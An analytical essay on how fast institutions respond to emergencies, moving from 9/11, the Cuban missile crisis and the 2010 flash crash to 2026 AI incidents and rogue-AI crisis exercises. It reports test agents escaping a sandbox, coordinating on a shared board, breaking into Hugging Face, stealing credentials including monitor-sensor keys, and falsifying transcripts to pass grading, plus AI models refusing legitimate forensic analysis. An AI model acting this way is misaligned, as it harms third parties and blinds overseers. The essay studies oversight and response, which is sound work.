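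Boston had already saved time by ignoring the official procedure. A request for fighters was supposed to go through the headquarters of the FAA, which runs American air traffic control, to the Pentagon and the defense secretary's office, then down to an air base. The procedure assumed that a hijacked aircraft would be easy to identify and that its hijackers would want to land it.

The military had no advance notice about the other three aircraft. FAA headquarters knew by 9.34 that hijackers had taken United Airlines Flight 93. When the FAA's command centre raised the idea of sending fighters at 9.49, an official at headquarters replied that "everybody just left the room". Nobody had asked for military help by 10.03, when the aircraft crashed in Pennsylvania as its passengers fought the hijackers.

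Vice President Dick Cheney authorised fighters to attack Flight 93 between 10.10 and 10.15, not knowing it had already crashed. His authorisation reached the regional air defence centre at 10.31, and officers there did not pass it on to their pilots. At 9.46 the aircraft was 29 minutes from Washington, so it could have arrived at about 10.15 if the passengers had not fought back. At around 10.30 Cheney authorised an attack on another incoming aircraft, which turned out to be a medical helicopter.

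Some decisions that morning were very quick. The general who approved the first take-off told his subordinate to launch the fighters, adding "we'll get authorities later". At 9.25, the FAA's command centre ordered a stop to all departures nationwide while executives at headquarters were still discussing whether to do so. After the Pentagon caught fire, the centre's operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft in the country to land, and about 4,500 did so safely. Nobody had given that order before, but landing an aircraft is routine, and Sliney's staff had working radio contact with nearly all the pilots.

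### Days over Cuba, months over Kuwait

On 14 October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Analysts identified them the next day, and President Kennedy saw the pictures on 16 October. On the evening of 22 October, eight days after the flight, he announced a naval "quarantine" to stop more weapons from arriving. It took effect on 24 October, and four days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

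The first missiles had reached Cuba about five weeks before anyone photographed them, so detection took far longer than the response. Most of the response time went to deciding what to do, and Kennedy used it well. Many of his advisers first favoured an air strike, and he later said that he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had had to act in the first 24 hours. An invasion might well have followed a strike, and it would have met Soviet troops with short-range nuclear weapons that the Americans did not know were there.

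Kennedy could deliberate for a week because some of the missiles were not yet ready to fire and the Soviet Union did not know he had found them. People responding to a misaligned AI might also want to keep their discovery secret, but that would be difficult if they discussed it on computers the AI could read.

Moving an army takes longer. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and overran it in about two days. On 6 August, Saudi Arabia agreed to accept American forces, and the first fighters and paratroopers began arriving within about two days. They could discourage a further Iraqi advance but could not recapture Kuwait. Recapturing it required hundreds of thousands of troops, and most of their tanks and supplies had to come by sea. The air war began 168 days after the invasion, and the fighting ended on 28 February 1991, after 210 days. Better warning or a faster decision would not have removed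 most of this delay, and the coalition could take that long only because Kuwait's occupation was reversible.

### Why warnings go unused

In July 1990, the Iraqi army massed on the Kuwaiti border in plain view. On 25 July, eight days before the invasion, Charles Allen, the CIA's national intelligence officer for warning, told the US government that war was likely. Senior officials gave more weight to Arab leaders' assurances that Iraq was bluffing.

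In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter asked why Japan's attack on Hawaii in December 1941 surprised a government that was reading Japanese diplomatic codes and had sent its commanders a war warning ten days earlier. She concluded that the United States had plenty of relevant information, but it was mixed with far more that pointed elsewhere, and the signals that mattered were easy to pick out only after the attack. On the morning of the attack, at 7.02, 53 minutes before it began, two soldiers at a radar station saw a large group of aircraft approaching. The officer they telephoned assumed these were American bombers due from California and told them not to worry.

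In *Surprise Attack* (1982), the political scientist Richard Betts compared a series of sudden attacks and found that the victims usually had some warning. They lost time because their leaders did not believe the warning, disagreed about what it meant, or feared that mobilising would provoke the war they wanted to avoid. On this account, better intelligence helps less than one might expect, because the delay comes after the information arrives.

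Earlier false alarms make people more likely to disbelieve later warnings. In the spring of 1973, Israel partly mobilised at considerable expense for an Egyptian attack that did not come. When similar signs appeared that autumn and Egypt passed off its preparations as military exercises, Israel's leaders waited. They ordered a large mobilisation only on the morning of 6 October, hours before Egypt and Syria attacked, although the reserves needed about two days to assemble.

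Wohlstetter and Betts studied attacks that achieved surprise. Their cases leave out the times when a government believed a warning and the enemy called off the attack, so they can't be used to estimate how often warnings fail. But the attackers hid their preparations and planted false explanations, which makes these cases more relevant to a misaligned AI than outbreaks or banking crises are. The Egyptian example is an especially difficult problem for defenders, because an opponent could deliberately cause false alarms before the real attack.

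### Safeguards that act without a fresh decision

One way to keep disbelief from delaying a response is to automate the first step. When instruments at a nuclear reactor detect a dangerous condition, such as a strong earthquake, control rods move into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. This worked at all three operating reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan when an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the reaction stops. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami knocked out the power that the cooling systems needed. The operators lacked the means to keep the fuel cool, and all three cores melted over the next few days.

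Power grids have relays that disconnect a line in a fraction of a second if they detect a fault. This protects the equipment, but it can spread a failure. On 14 August 2003, an alarm program at an electricity company in Ohio stopped working at 2.14 p.m., and the company's operators did not realise that major lines were failing from 3.05 onwards. Just before 4.06, heavy load on another important line triggered a relay meant for faults. The relay disconnected the line, and its power shifted to other lines, which their own relays then disconnected. By 4.13 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity. The operators might have prevented this by cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron in time, but with the alarm broken they did not know they needed to.

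### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices can also fall in a cascade. Many investors place stop orders, which automatically sell a share or contract once its price drops to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next one.

On 6 May 2010, American markets were already falling, partly because of worries about Greek debt. By 2.42 p.m. the Dow Jones share index was down 3.9% from the previous day. It lost about another 5.5% in the next five minutes, then recovered almost all of that further loss in about a minute and a half. This chronology comes from *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (Schapiro, 2010), which the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) presented to senators.

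Some of the selling came from a fund manager's computer program. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, between 2.32 and 2.45. The exchange that runs the E-mini market had an automatic safeguard that pauses trading if stop orders would push the price outside a set range, which was six index points, or about 0.6%, that day. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, which gives buyers time to appear.

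The five-second pause began at 2.45 and 28 seconds, exactly when the E-mini reached its lowest price of the day, according to *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) by CME Group, which operates the exchange. Buyers came in and the price rose, even though the fund manager's program kept selling until 2.51. CME Group naturally gives its own safeguard much of the credit, and nobody can know what would have happened without it, but the timing makes a coincidence unlikely.

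The pause covered only one market. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some individual shares, but computers sent the orders to other exchanges that had not slowed down. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had been worth about $40, sold for one cent nearly two and a half minutes after the E-mini had started to recover. The rule for halting the whole stock market was not triggered, because it required a fall of 10% and the Dow fell by at most 9.16%. Exchanges later cancelled trades in 326 securities whose prices had moved by 60% or more.

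Regulators approved a new rule 35 days after the crash, which was quick by their own standards. Schapiro met the heads of the exchanges four days after the crash, the exchanges proposed the rule the following week, and the SEC (2010) approved it on 10 June. It required every exchange to stop trading a share in the S&P 500 for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. In September, the SEC extended the pauses to more shares and some funds.

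The workplace safety standards that GAO timed took 93 months on average. The exchanges could move much faster because they wanted the rule, wrote it themselves, and asked for only a six-month trial, and because the SEC could already approve it after a ten-day public comment period.

Investigators took much longer to explain what had happened. On 20 May, Schapiro could not yet completely rule out hacking or a typing error. The regulators published their final report almost five months after the crash, and it described the fund manager's sales. In 2015, American prosecutors also accused a trader near London, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with orders he never meant to complete. The five-second pause needed almost no recognition time because it reacted to the price, whatever was moving it.

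### The conditions for a fast response

A price is easy to measure, and satellites can be built to detect the heat pattern of a missile's engine. Air traffic controllers in 2001 had no comparable signal, because an aircraft that stops answering may just have a broken radio. Some signs of an AI emergency are nearly as clear as a price. A developer can set an alarm for a model's parameters leaving its computers, or for a program using computing power that nobody assigned to it. An alarm for persuasion would be much harder to define, because a message from an AI that is recruiting an official may look like any other helpful message.

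The sensor also has to be one the opponent can't tamper with. Officers could dismiss the display on 3 June 1980 because the satellites and radars sent some of their data by a separate path. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the same officers would have coped with a real attack if someone had fed them false data first. An AI inside a monitoring system could feed operators false data in this way. A power meter on a data centre, with no connection to its network, would be harder to fool, though it would reveal little about what the computers were doing.

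Bomber crews had practised running to their aircraft. American air defence had also held exercises before 2001 against terrorists using aircraft as weapons, but the 9/11 Commission found that the planners assumed the aircraft would come from abroad, leaving time to identify it and send up fighters. A developer can rehearse stopping its own model and could probably do it within minutes. If copies are running on strangers' computers in several countries, someone has to find them before they can be stopped, and drills at the developer's offices won't shorten that search much.

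Authority was easiest to grant in advance for small, reversible steps. The controller at Strategic Air Command could have engines started on his own judgement, but only the president could order a nuclear attack. Gruetzemacher's proposal for AI circuit-breakers divides authority similarly, leaving the most drastic measures for people to decide. Pausing one company's model resembles starting the engines. Cutting power to other companies' data centres is closer to shooting down an airliner, for which permission came too late in 2001.

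A safeguard can have a more sensitive trigger when false alarms cause less disruption. A five-second pause in E-mini trading causes very little, so the exchange could set its limit at about 0.6%. Halting the whole stock market causes far more, so the limit was 10%, and the flash crash stayed just below it. Pausing an AI model for a minute might cause little disruption, but stopping it for a day would cause a lot if hospitals and banks depended on it. Its operators would want a high threshold for the longer stop, and an AI that knew the threshold could try to stay below it.

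In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for launching nuclear missiles if contact with the country's leaders was lost and nuclear weapons were exploding. The National Security Archive notes that a few officers in a bunker would still have had to act before a launch. The designers accepted the danger of a mistaken launch so that the country could retaliate even after an attack had killed everyone with the authority to order it.

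An AI emergency would best meet the conditions for a fast response while the system was still confined to its developer's data centre. The developer could choose the sensors, practise the shutdown and decide how many false alarms to tolerate. The developer would have to do this before the system escaped, and probably against the wishes of anyone who lost money during each pause.

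## AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 and how fast developers and governments reacted

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share models and data. OpenAI was well placed to detect and stop them because the models ran on its own computers, it kept records of what they did, and it could shut them down without asking anyone's permission. Even so, it did not learn that its models were responsible until a week after Hugging Face had cut them off.

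The models were taking ExploitGym, a set of about 900 tests of whether an AI can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran many copies at once as agents and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. Some of the tests were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of them, and agents stuck on these looked for other ways to pass.

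| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team noticed at around this time |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded a shared server, which went down | OpenAI opened a security incident and took the server offline |
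| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | |
| 11 July | Entered Hugging Face's systems | |
| 13 July | Took their last recorded action there | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI received an alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion |
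| 21 July | | OpenAI announced the link |

### Warnings before the break-in

The 27 June alert came 14 days before the break-in. Responders identified which test the activity came from and saw that agents were leaving one another messages on a shared server. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

On 5 July, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, had a rebuilt server running early the next morning and told the software's maker about the flaw. They handled the security fault quickly and competently, but the agents still had tests they could not pass by permitted means. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had internet access again less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

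OpenAI explains that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at the time or see why it mattered. Most of the delay was therefore the time they took to recognize the problem. OpenAI could have stopped a test for a day without a minister's approval and without loss to anyone outside the company. The delay came after the warning, as it did in the surprise attacks that Betts studied.

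Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats these episodes as failures to act, and OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Warning signs are easier to recognize after the event, as Wohlstetter found with Pearl Harbor, and AI agents cheat on tests often enough that staff could have taken this for routine cheating. That is a better excuse for not acting in May than in July, when the agents had already taken over a server.

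### The victim noticed before the developer

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says only that the attack was detected "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents took their last recorded action at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. A two-day gap would put detection on Saturday 11 July, the day the intrusion began, which is hard to reconcile with "earlier this week" because that Saturday fell in the week before the disclosure.

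The agents first obtained internal information from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. On either account, Hugging Face noticed within two days and ten hours. OpenAI's alert came eight days and seven hours after the agents first obtained the information, so the developer took at least three times as long as the victim.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| OpenAI team sees unauthorised internet access to break-in | About 46 days |
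| Alert of 27 June to break-in | 14 days |
| Security incident of 5 July to break-in | 5 days 9 hours |
| Break-in to detection by Hugging Face | At most 2 days 10 hours |
| Break-in to Hugging Face's public disclosure | 5 days |
| Break-in to OpenAI's alert | 8 days 7 hours |
| OpenAI's alert to the first tests being stopped | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI's alert to the link with Hugging Face | About 1 day |
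| Link to public announcement | About 1 day |

Even the figure of eight days is generous to OpenAI, because the alert of 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, not the intrusion at Hugging Face. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.) On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face again so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because the intruder had stolen them. OpenAI's first public statement (OpenAI, 2026) said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity "internally". This is true of the activity on 19 July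 but gives a generous impression of how the company learned of its agents' role in the Hugging Face intrusion.

Both companies were faster than the two-week median for intrusions that Mandiant investigates. But the intruders in those cases are people, and the agents worked faster. They went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours, over a weekend. A team that began investigating on Monday morning would have been too late to prevent that.

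Hugging Face was also slow to recognise the attack. Its security tools produced signals while the attack was under way, but according to noze, the company did not raise their priority or connect them. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Staff also had to work out what about 17,600 separate actions had achieved. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, they first asked Anthropic's models to analyse the records. The models refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own computers, and says this let it do in hours what would usually take days.

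The company also had some luck. While fighting off the intrusion, it retrieved the agents' own logs from an outside service the agents had been using as a base, according to passages quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Without those logs, the reconstruction would have been much less detailed.

By 16 July Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it, but not whose system it was. Identifying the developer took only four more days, because the developer found the evidence on its own systems and said so. Governments took months to identify who was behind WannaCry and NotPetya. Investigators might have needed months here too if the developer had deleted its records or kept quiet.

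### Stopping the tests

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, at 14:43, the agents stole credentials that let them read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. Shortly before 16:00, they took full control of one of the underlying machines. The sensor credentials would have been very useful to an AI that wanted to stop its operators from seeing what it was doing.

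One of the models involved that day had not taken part in the Hugging Face intrusion. It found key material that earlier agents left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the same server software. The relapse Gruetzemacher warns about therefore happened twice in two weeks, after the rebuild of 6 July and again on 19 July.

OpenAI blocked all new ExploitGym runs on 20 July, but effect time continued after the tests were halted. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using the research model's family, and on 25 July the company stopped training and running the model itself. On 29 July it shut down one more version that it had since found running at low volume. OpenAI spent some of those ten days deciding how far to go, so they do not show how fast it could have shut everything down in an emergency. It is reasonable to expect a developer to stop a known program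 within minutes, but much less reasonable to expect it to know immediately about every copy, even on its own machines.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since introduced monitors that use AI to check its models' reasoning and actions for signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to get around security. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior, and the most severe alerts page people at any hour. The safety, security and research teams are now expected to pause the activity behind such a severe alert unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

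The pause rule is a pre-authorised response with a deadline. Like the Independent Panel's proposed rule for new respiratory diseases, it treats the danger as real until someone shows otherwise. OpenAI loses only some research time during a pause, so the rule is much easier to adopt than one for grounding aircraft.

If someone had received a page at 12:03 on 19 July and paused the tests half an hour later, the agents would have stopped more than two hours before they stole the credentials at 14:43. If notification had also taken the full 30 minutes, they would still have stopped about an hour and 40 minutes before the theft. This rough estimate assumes that responders would have known what to pause, but they only later connected the alert with ExploitGym. OpenAI is building tools to find and halt tests across the company, and is working on a way to end them automatically when nobody answers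 a page.

The company also says that if the reasoning monitors it had deployed by August had been running in July, they would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It had already been using such monitoring, but mainly on internal coding work and much less on research like this. The response needed an hour, so a day's warning would have easily met the timing condition.

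That claim is only about whether an alarm would have sounded, however, and OpenAI had already received alarms. The alert on 27 June gave it two weeks' warning, which it did not use. The new rule might have forced a pause that day, since responders had confirmed that the activity was real, though they judged it tolerable, and so could not have shown that the alert was false. But the alert came from an ordinary network-security tool, and it is hard to say whether it would have counted as "most severe" under the new system. The next incident will also be harder to detect than the one in OpenAI's retrospective check, because by August the company knew what to look for. And staff who are repeatedly paged at night for false alarms may start finding reasons to dismiss alerts before the rule forces a pause.

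### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and their report came out on the same day as OpenAI's. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

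The speed at which the agents organised is probably the most useful finding in the report for estimating how fast a takeover could happen. One agent posted the first message on the main board on the evening of 8 July. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the board and had exchanged over a thousand messages. By the afternoon of 11 July, most of the agents then active on the board had joined the attack. OpenAI was supplying the new participants by launching further batches of tests on 10 and 11 July, so this growth was not like an outbreak's.

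The attack also shrank partly for reasons unrelated to defence. Hugging Face recorded 7,677 actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on the day it cut off access. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and METR does not know why.

METR found that the agents had looked for ways to falsify the transcripts of their work to improve their test scores, because they wrongly believed that an automatic grader would read them. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, the agents had succeeded in some places, always on a small scale. OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to fool human reviewers. The falsification still bears directly on the 30-minute rule, because a monitor that reads transcripts depends on their accuracy.

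The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits and read their material with the help of AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal start as 26 June, though nearly all the transcripts it read date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies, and METR did not see the company's report before publication. There is therefore good outside evidence for what the agents did and how fast, but OpenAI is the only source for the decisions of 27 June and 5 July, the response on 19 July and the claim about being paged a day early. Much of OpenAI's account is unflattering, which is a reason to believe it, but the claim about the new monitors is the part most favourable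 to the company.

### Other incidents, and what intent would change

OpenAI disclosed a separate escape on 20 July, the day before it admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* notes that an unreleased model got out of its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, and that OpenAI paused the model. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also broken into real systems during pre-release testing.

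In two incidents from 2025, developers reacted faster, or at least earlier. In April, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with bad ideas. Within two days it concluded that the update was a mistake. It began withdrawing the update the next day and took about 24 hours to finish. Users had complained loudly and in public, so OpenAI did not have to search for the problem. Some of its testers had thought before the release that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its measurements looked good.

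In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, and believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. It spent the next ten days tracing the operation, closing accounts and warning victims, and told the public in November. This was misuse, because people directed the attack, but it shows that a developer can monitor customers who use its models through a service it controls. In July 2026, the gap was in OpenAI's monitoring of its own research.

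None of these systems was trying to take power. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini that whenever the July agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they used a setting that simulates the command without carrying it out. The agents were trying to pass a test, and their activity was easy to notice. A system trying to stay hidden could have moved more slowly, avoided overloading a server, and kept away from a company likely to notice it. With the same defences, OpenAI would therefore probably have taken longer to detect a deliberate opponent with the same abilities.

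Other features of the case support the opposite conclusion. OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards, had assigned the models hacking tasks, and had not yet extended its best monitoring to this kind of test. It has since fixed some of these problems. A developer that has just had such an incident may react quickly to the next one, as South Korea did to COVID-19 after MERS, as long as it still remembers the incident and still funds its preparations.

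These cases show that a leading developer may not notice within a week when its own models attack another company, and that staff who see a warning may not stop the test. There are too few cases to estimate a typical reaction time or a probability of failure, and they include only incidents that somebody discovered and chose to disclose.

### What governments did in July

Hugging Face had told law-enforcement agencies about the intrusion by 16 July. According to CTech, Reuters reported that the FBI had received an alert before OpenAI noticed anything. The date of that alert is unclear, and the FBI declined to comment to Forlini. So some officials may have known for several days that an AI had broken into an American company without knowing it was OpenAI's.

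The visible government response to OpenAI's 21 July announcement took two days. On 23 July a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). This was a modest response, but OpenAI had already halted the tests, so there was little left for the government to order.

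The same day, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The secretary of homeland security could order a developer to use that ability after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes this as a power for certain emergencies, and the bill's text includes a "loss-of-control scenario" in which a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. A bipartisan group of six House members proposed a separate bill that would require independent security audits.

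The power to give orders would have made no difference in July, because nobody knew which company to send an order to until 20 July, and OpenAI had begun stopping the tests on 19 July. The duty to maintain a working off switch might have helped more, by shortening the ten days OpenAI spent finding and shutting down the remaining versions. Neither measure would have helped anyone recognise the problem sooner, and recognising it took most of the time.

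Introducing a bill takes very little agreement, and neither of these bills appears to have become law by early December, about 135 days later. That delay is consistent with how slowly Congress acted after SolarWinds. The state laws on AI incidents did not cover the intrusion, but state officials used their existing investigative powers. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, about five weeks after the announcement, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve its documents.

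### An order in three days

The federal government had moved much faster against a different company a month before the intrusion. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable 5. Both returned on 1 July. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

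The order came three days after the launch. The United States took as long to ground the 737 MAX after its second crash, but this time it acted before anyone had died. The department could probably move this fast because it already had export controls, which let officials restrict a technology without going to Congress. If so, the United States can act against an AI model within days when it has a power it can use, and creating a new power takes longer.

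A less favourable reading is that the department acted quickly because it did not take the time to understand the problem. Tom's Hardware puts the time offline at 18 days and reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a single filter, which blocked one technique for finding software flaws. If one filter was enough, withdrawing both models looks far broader than necessary. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, and officials may have used them because they were already available.

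Both readings are probably partly true. Officials often act quickly and with a poor understanding in the first days of an emergency, and a reversible order is a sensible way to buy time when they are unsure. The department may have needed those 18 days to find out that a filter would be enough. Whether the order was a reasonable precaution or a lucky guess depends on what officials knew on 12 June, which is unknown. The timing supports the narrower conclusion that decisions can be very quick when one agency holds the power and one company controls the product.

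The order targeted Fable 5, a public product that anyone could examine. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI's agents took administrator control of a server inside the company, and the next day staff decided to let the test continue. No one in government was in a position to object. Export controls would have fitted that situation badly, because OpenAI was not supplying the research model to anyone.

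The president's June executive order has a similar gap. It called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models for up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, citing the withdrawal of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's agreement, at the government's request, to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Early access could help detect problems weeks earlier in a model that a company plans to sell, but the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had no release date on which to base a review period.

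In September, after a summit with China, the United States announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Cuban missile crisis shows why it helps to set up such a channel early, since messages between Washington and Moscow could take half a day to arrive and the two governments agreed on a direct line only the following year. A channel could save hours if an AI were spreading through both countries' networks, or if one government mistook the other's runaway system for a deliberate attack. But the governments can use it to warn each other only after someone has recognized the incident, and in July OpenAI learned that the agents were its own only a week after they had left Hugging Face.

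## Crisis exercises and response plans for AI out of human control

OpenAI traced the July 2026 attack to its own agents and disclosed this, so governments did not have to identify the source themselves. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, has rehearsed a worse case, in which an attack kills people and nobody knows who is responsible.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the exercise in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with different players each time. In each two-hour session, the players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.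 Everyone in the fourth group was a current or former official.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The US government does not know who did it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate.

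The players' advice depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, before the agents spread further | Necessary partner |

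The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for China's help in shutting down networks. If the players wrongly blamed China in the first turn, they could lose the help they would need in the second. They also didn't know whether more attacks were coming, which made them favour more aggressive action. Slow attribution could therefore worsen the decision as well as delay it.

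RAND wrote the week between the attack and its attribution into the scenario, so it does not measure how long attribution would take. The players would have learned the attacker's identity in the second turn whatever they did. Governments took months to name the attackers behind SolarWinds, WannaCry and NotPetya. RAND also chose to withhold the attacker's identity at first, so the players unsurprisingly talked about it a lot. The more informative result is that their preferred responses were incompatible.

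### Orders that suit any attacker

Some responses made sense whoever was responsible. The players wanted to strengthen cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. A government can give such orders before it knows who attacked, so the time needed to identify the attacker no longer delays the whole response.

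The government would still need the means to carry out its plans. In all four runs, players wanted to shut down the machines most at risk but doubted that the United States could do it. They did not know which machines were in use or which were most vulnerable, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Private companies own most such machines, and some come from foreign manufacturers, so officials would need help from firms they might never have dealt with. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, because an attacker could disable a switch that relied on software. In two runs, players also worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

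In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the AI but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Every group also wanted a back channel to China set up before the crisis. Players in one run pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telecommunications they needed to coordinate any of this.

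Players also disagreed about the role of the public. Some thought ordinary people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, as a kind of civil defence. Others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

### Exercises with other scenarios

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers dealing with large-scale cyberattacks by criminals who were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had public funding. The players had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of its model's risks.

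In the second turn, a rival model appeared that was just as capable, had few safeguards, and was free for anyone to download. The criminals still controlled the attacks, so this was misuse and not loss of control. But there was no longer a company that the ministers could order to switch the model off, and an escaped AI would cause the same problem. They needed help from other countries, and negotiations were too slow.

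Players had different priorities in a scenario about disease. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs with 119 participants, in which someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and causes a pandemic. These players most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. That fits the outbreak records, where nobody can begin to respond until a health worker suspects something unusual.

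In an April 2025 exercise, the Institute for Security and Technology gave players ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, then added signs of foreign interference. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one participant, Peter Huang, as saying afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such a situation. He also doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover every contingency.

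The US government has held exercises with AI companies. In June 2024, more than 50 experts from government and industry, including staff from OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, spent four hours on a simulated AI incident, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA organised the exercise and did not disclose the scenario. It has since held a second exercise, as CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* reports.

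### Why exercises do not yield reaction times

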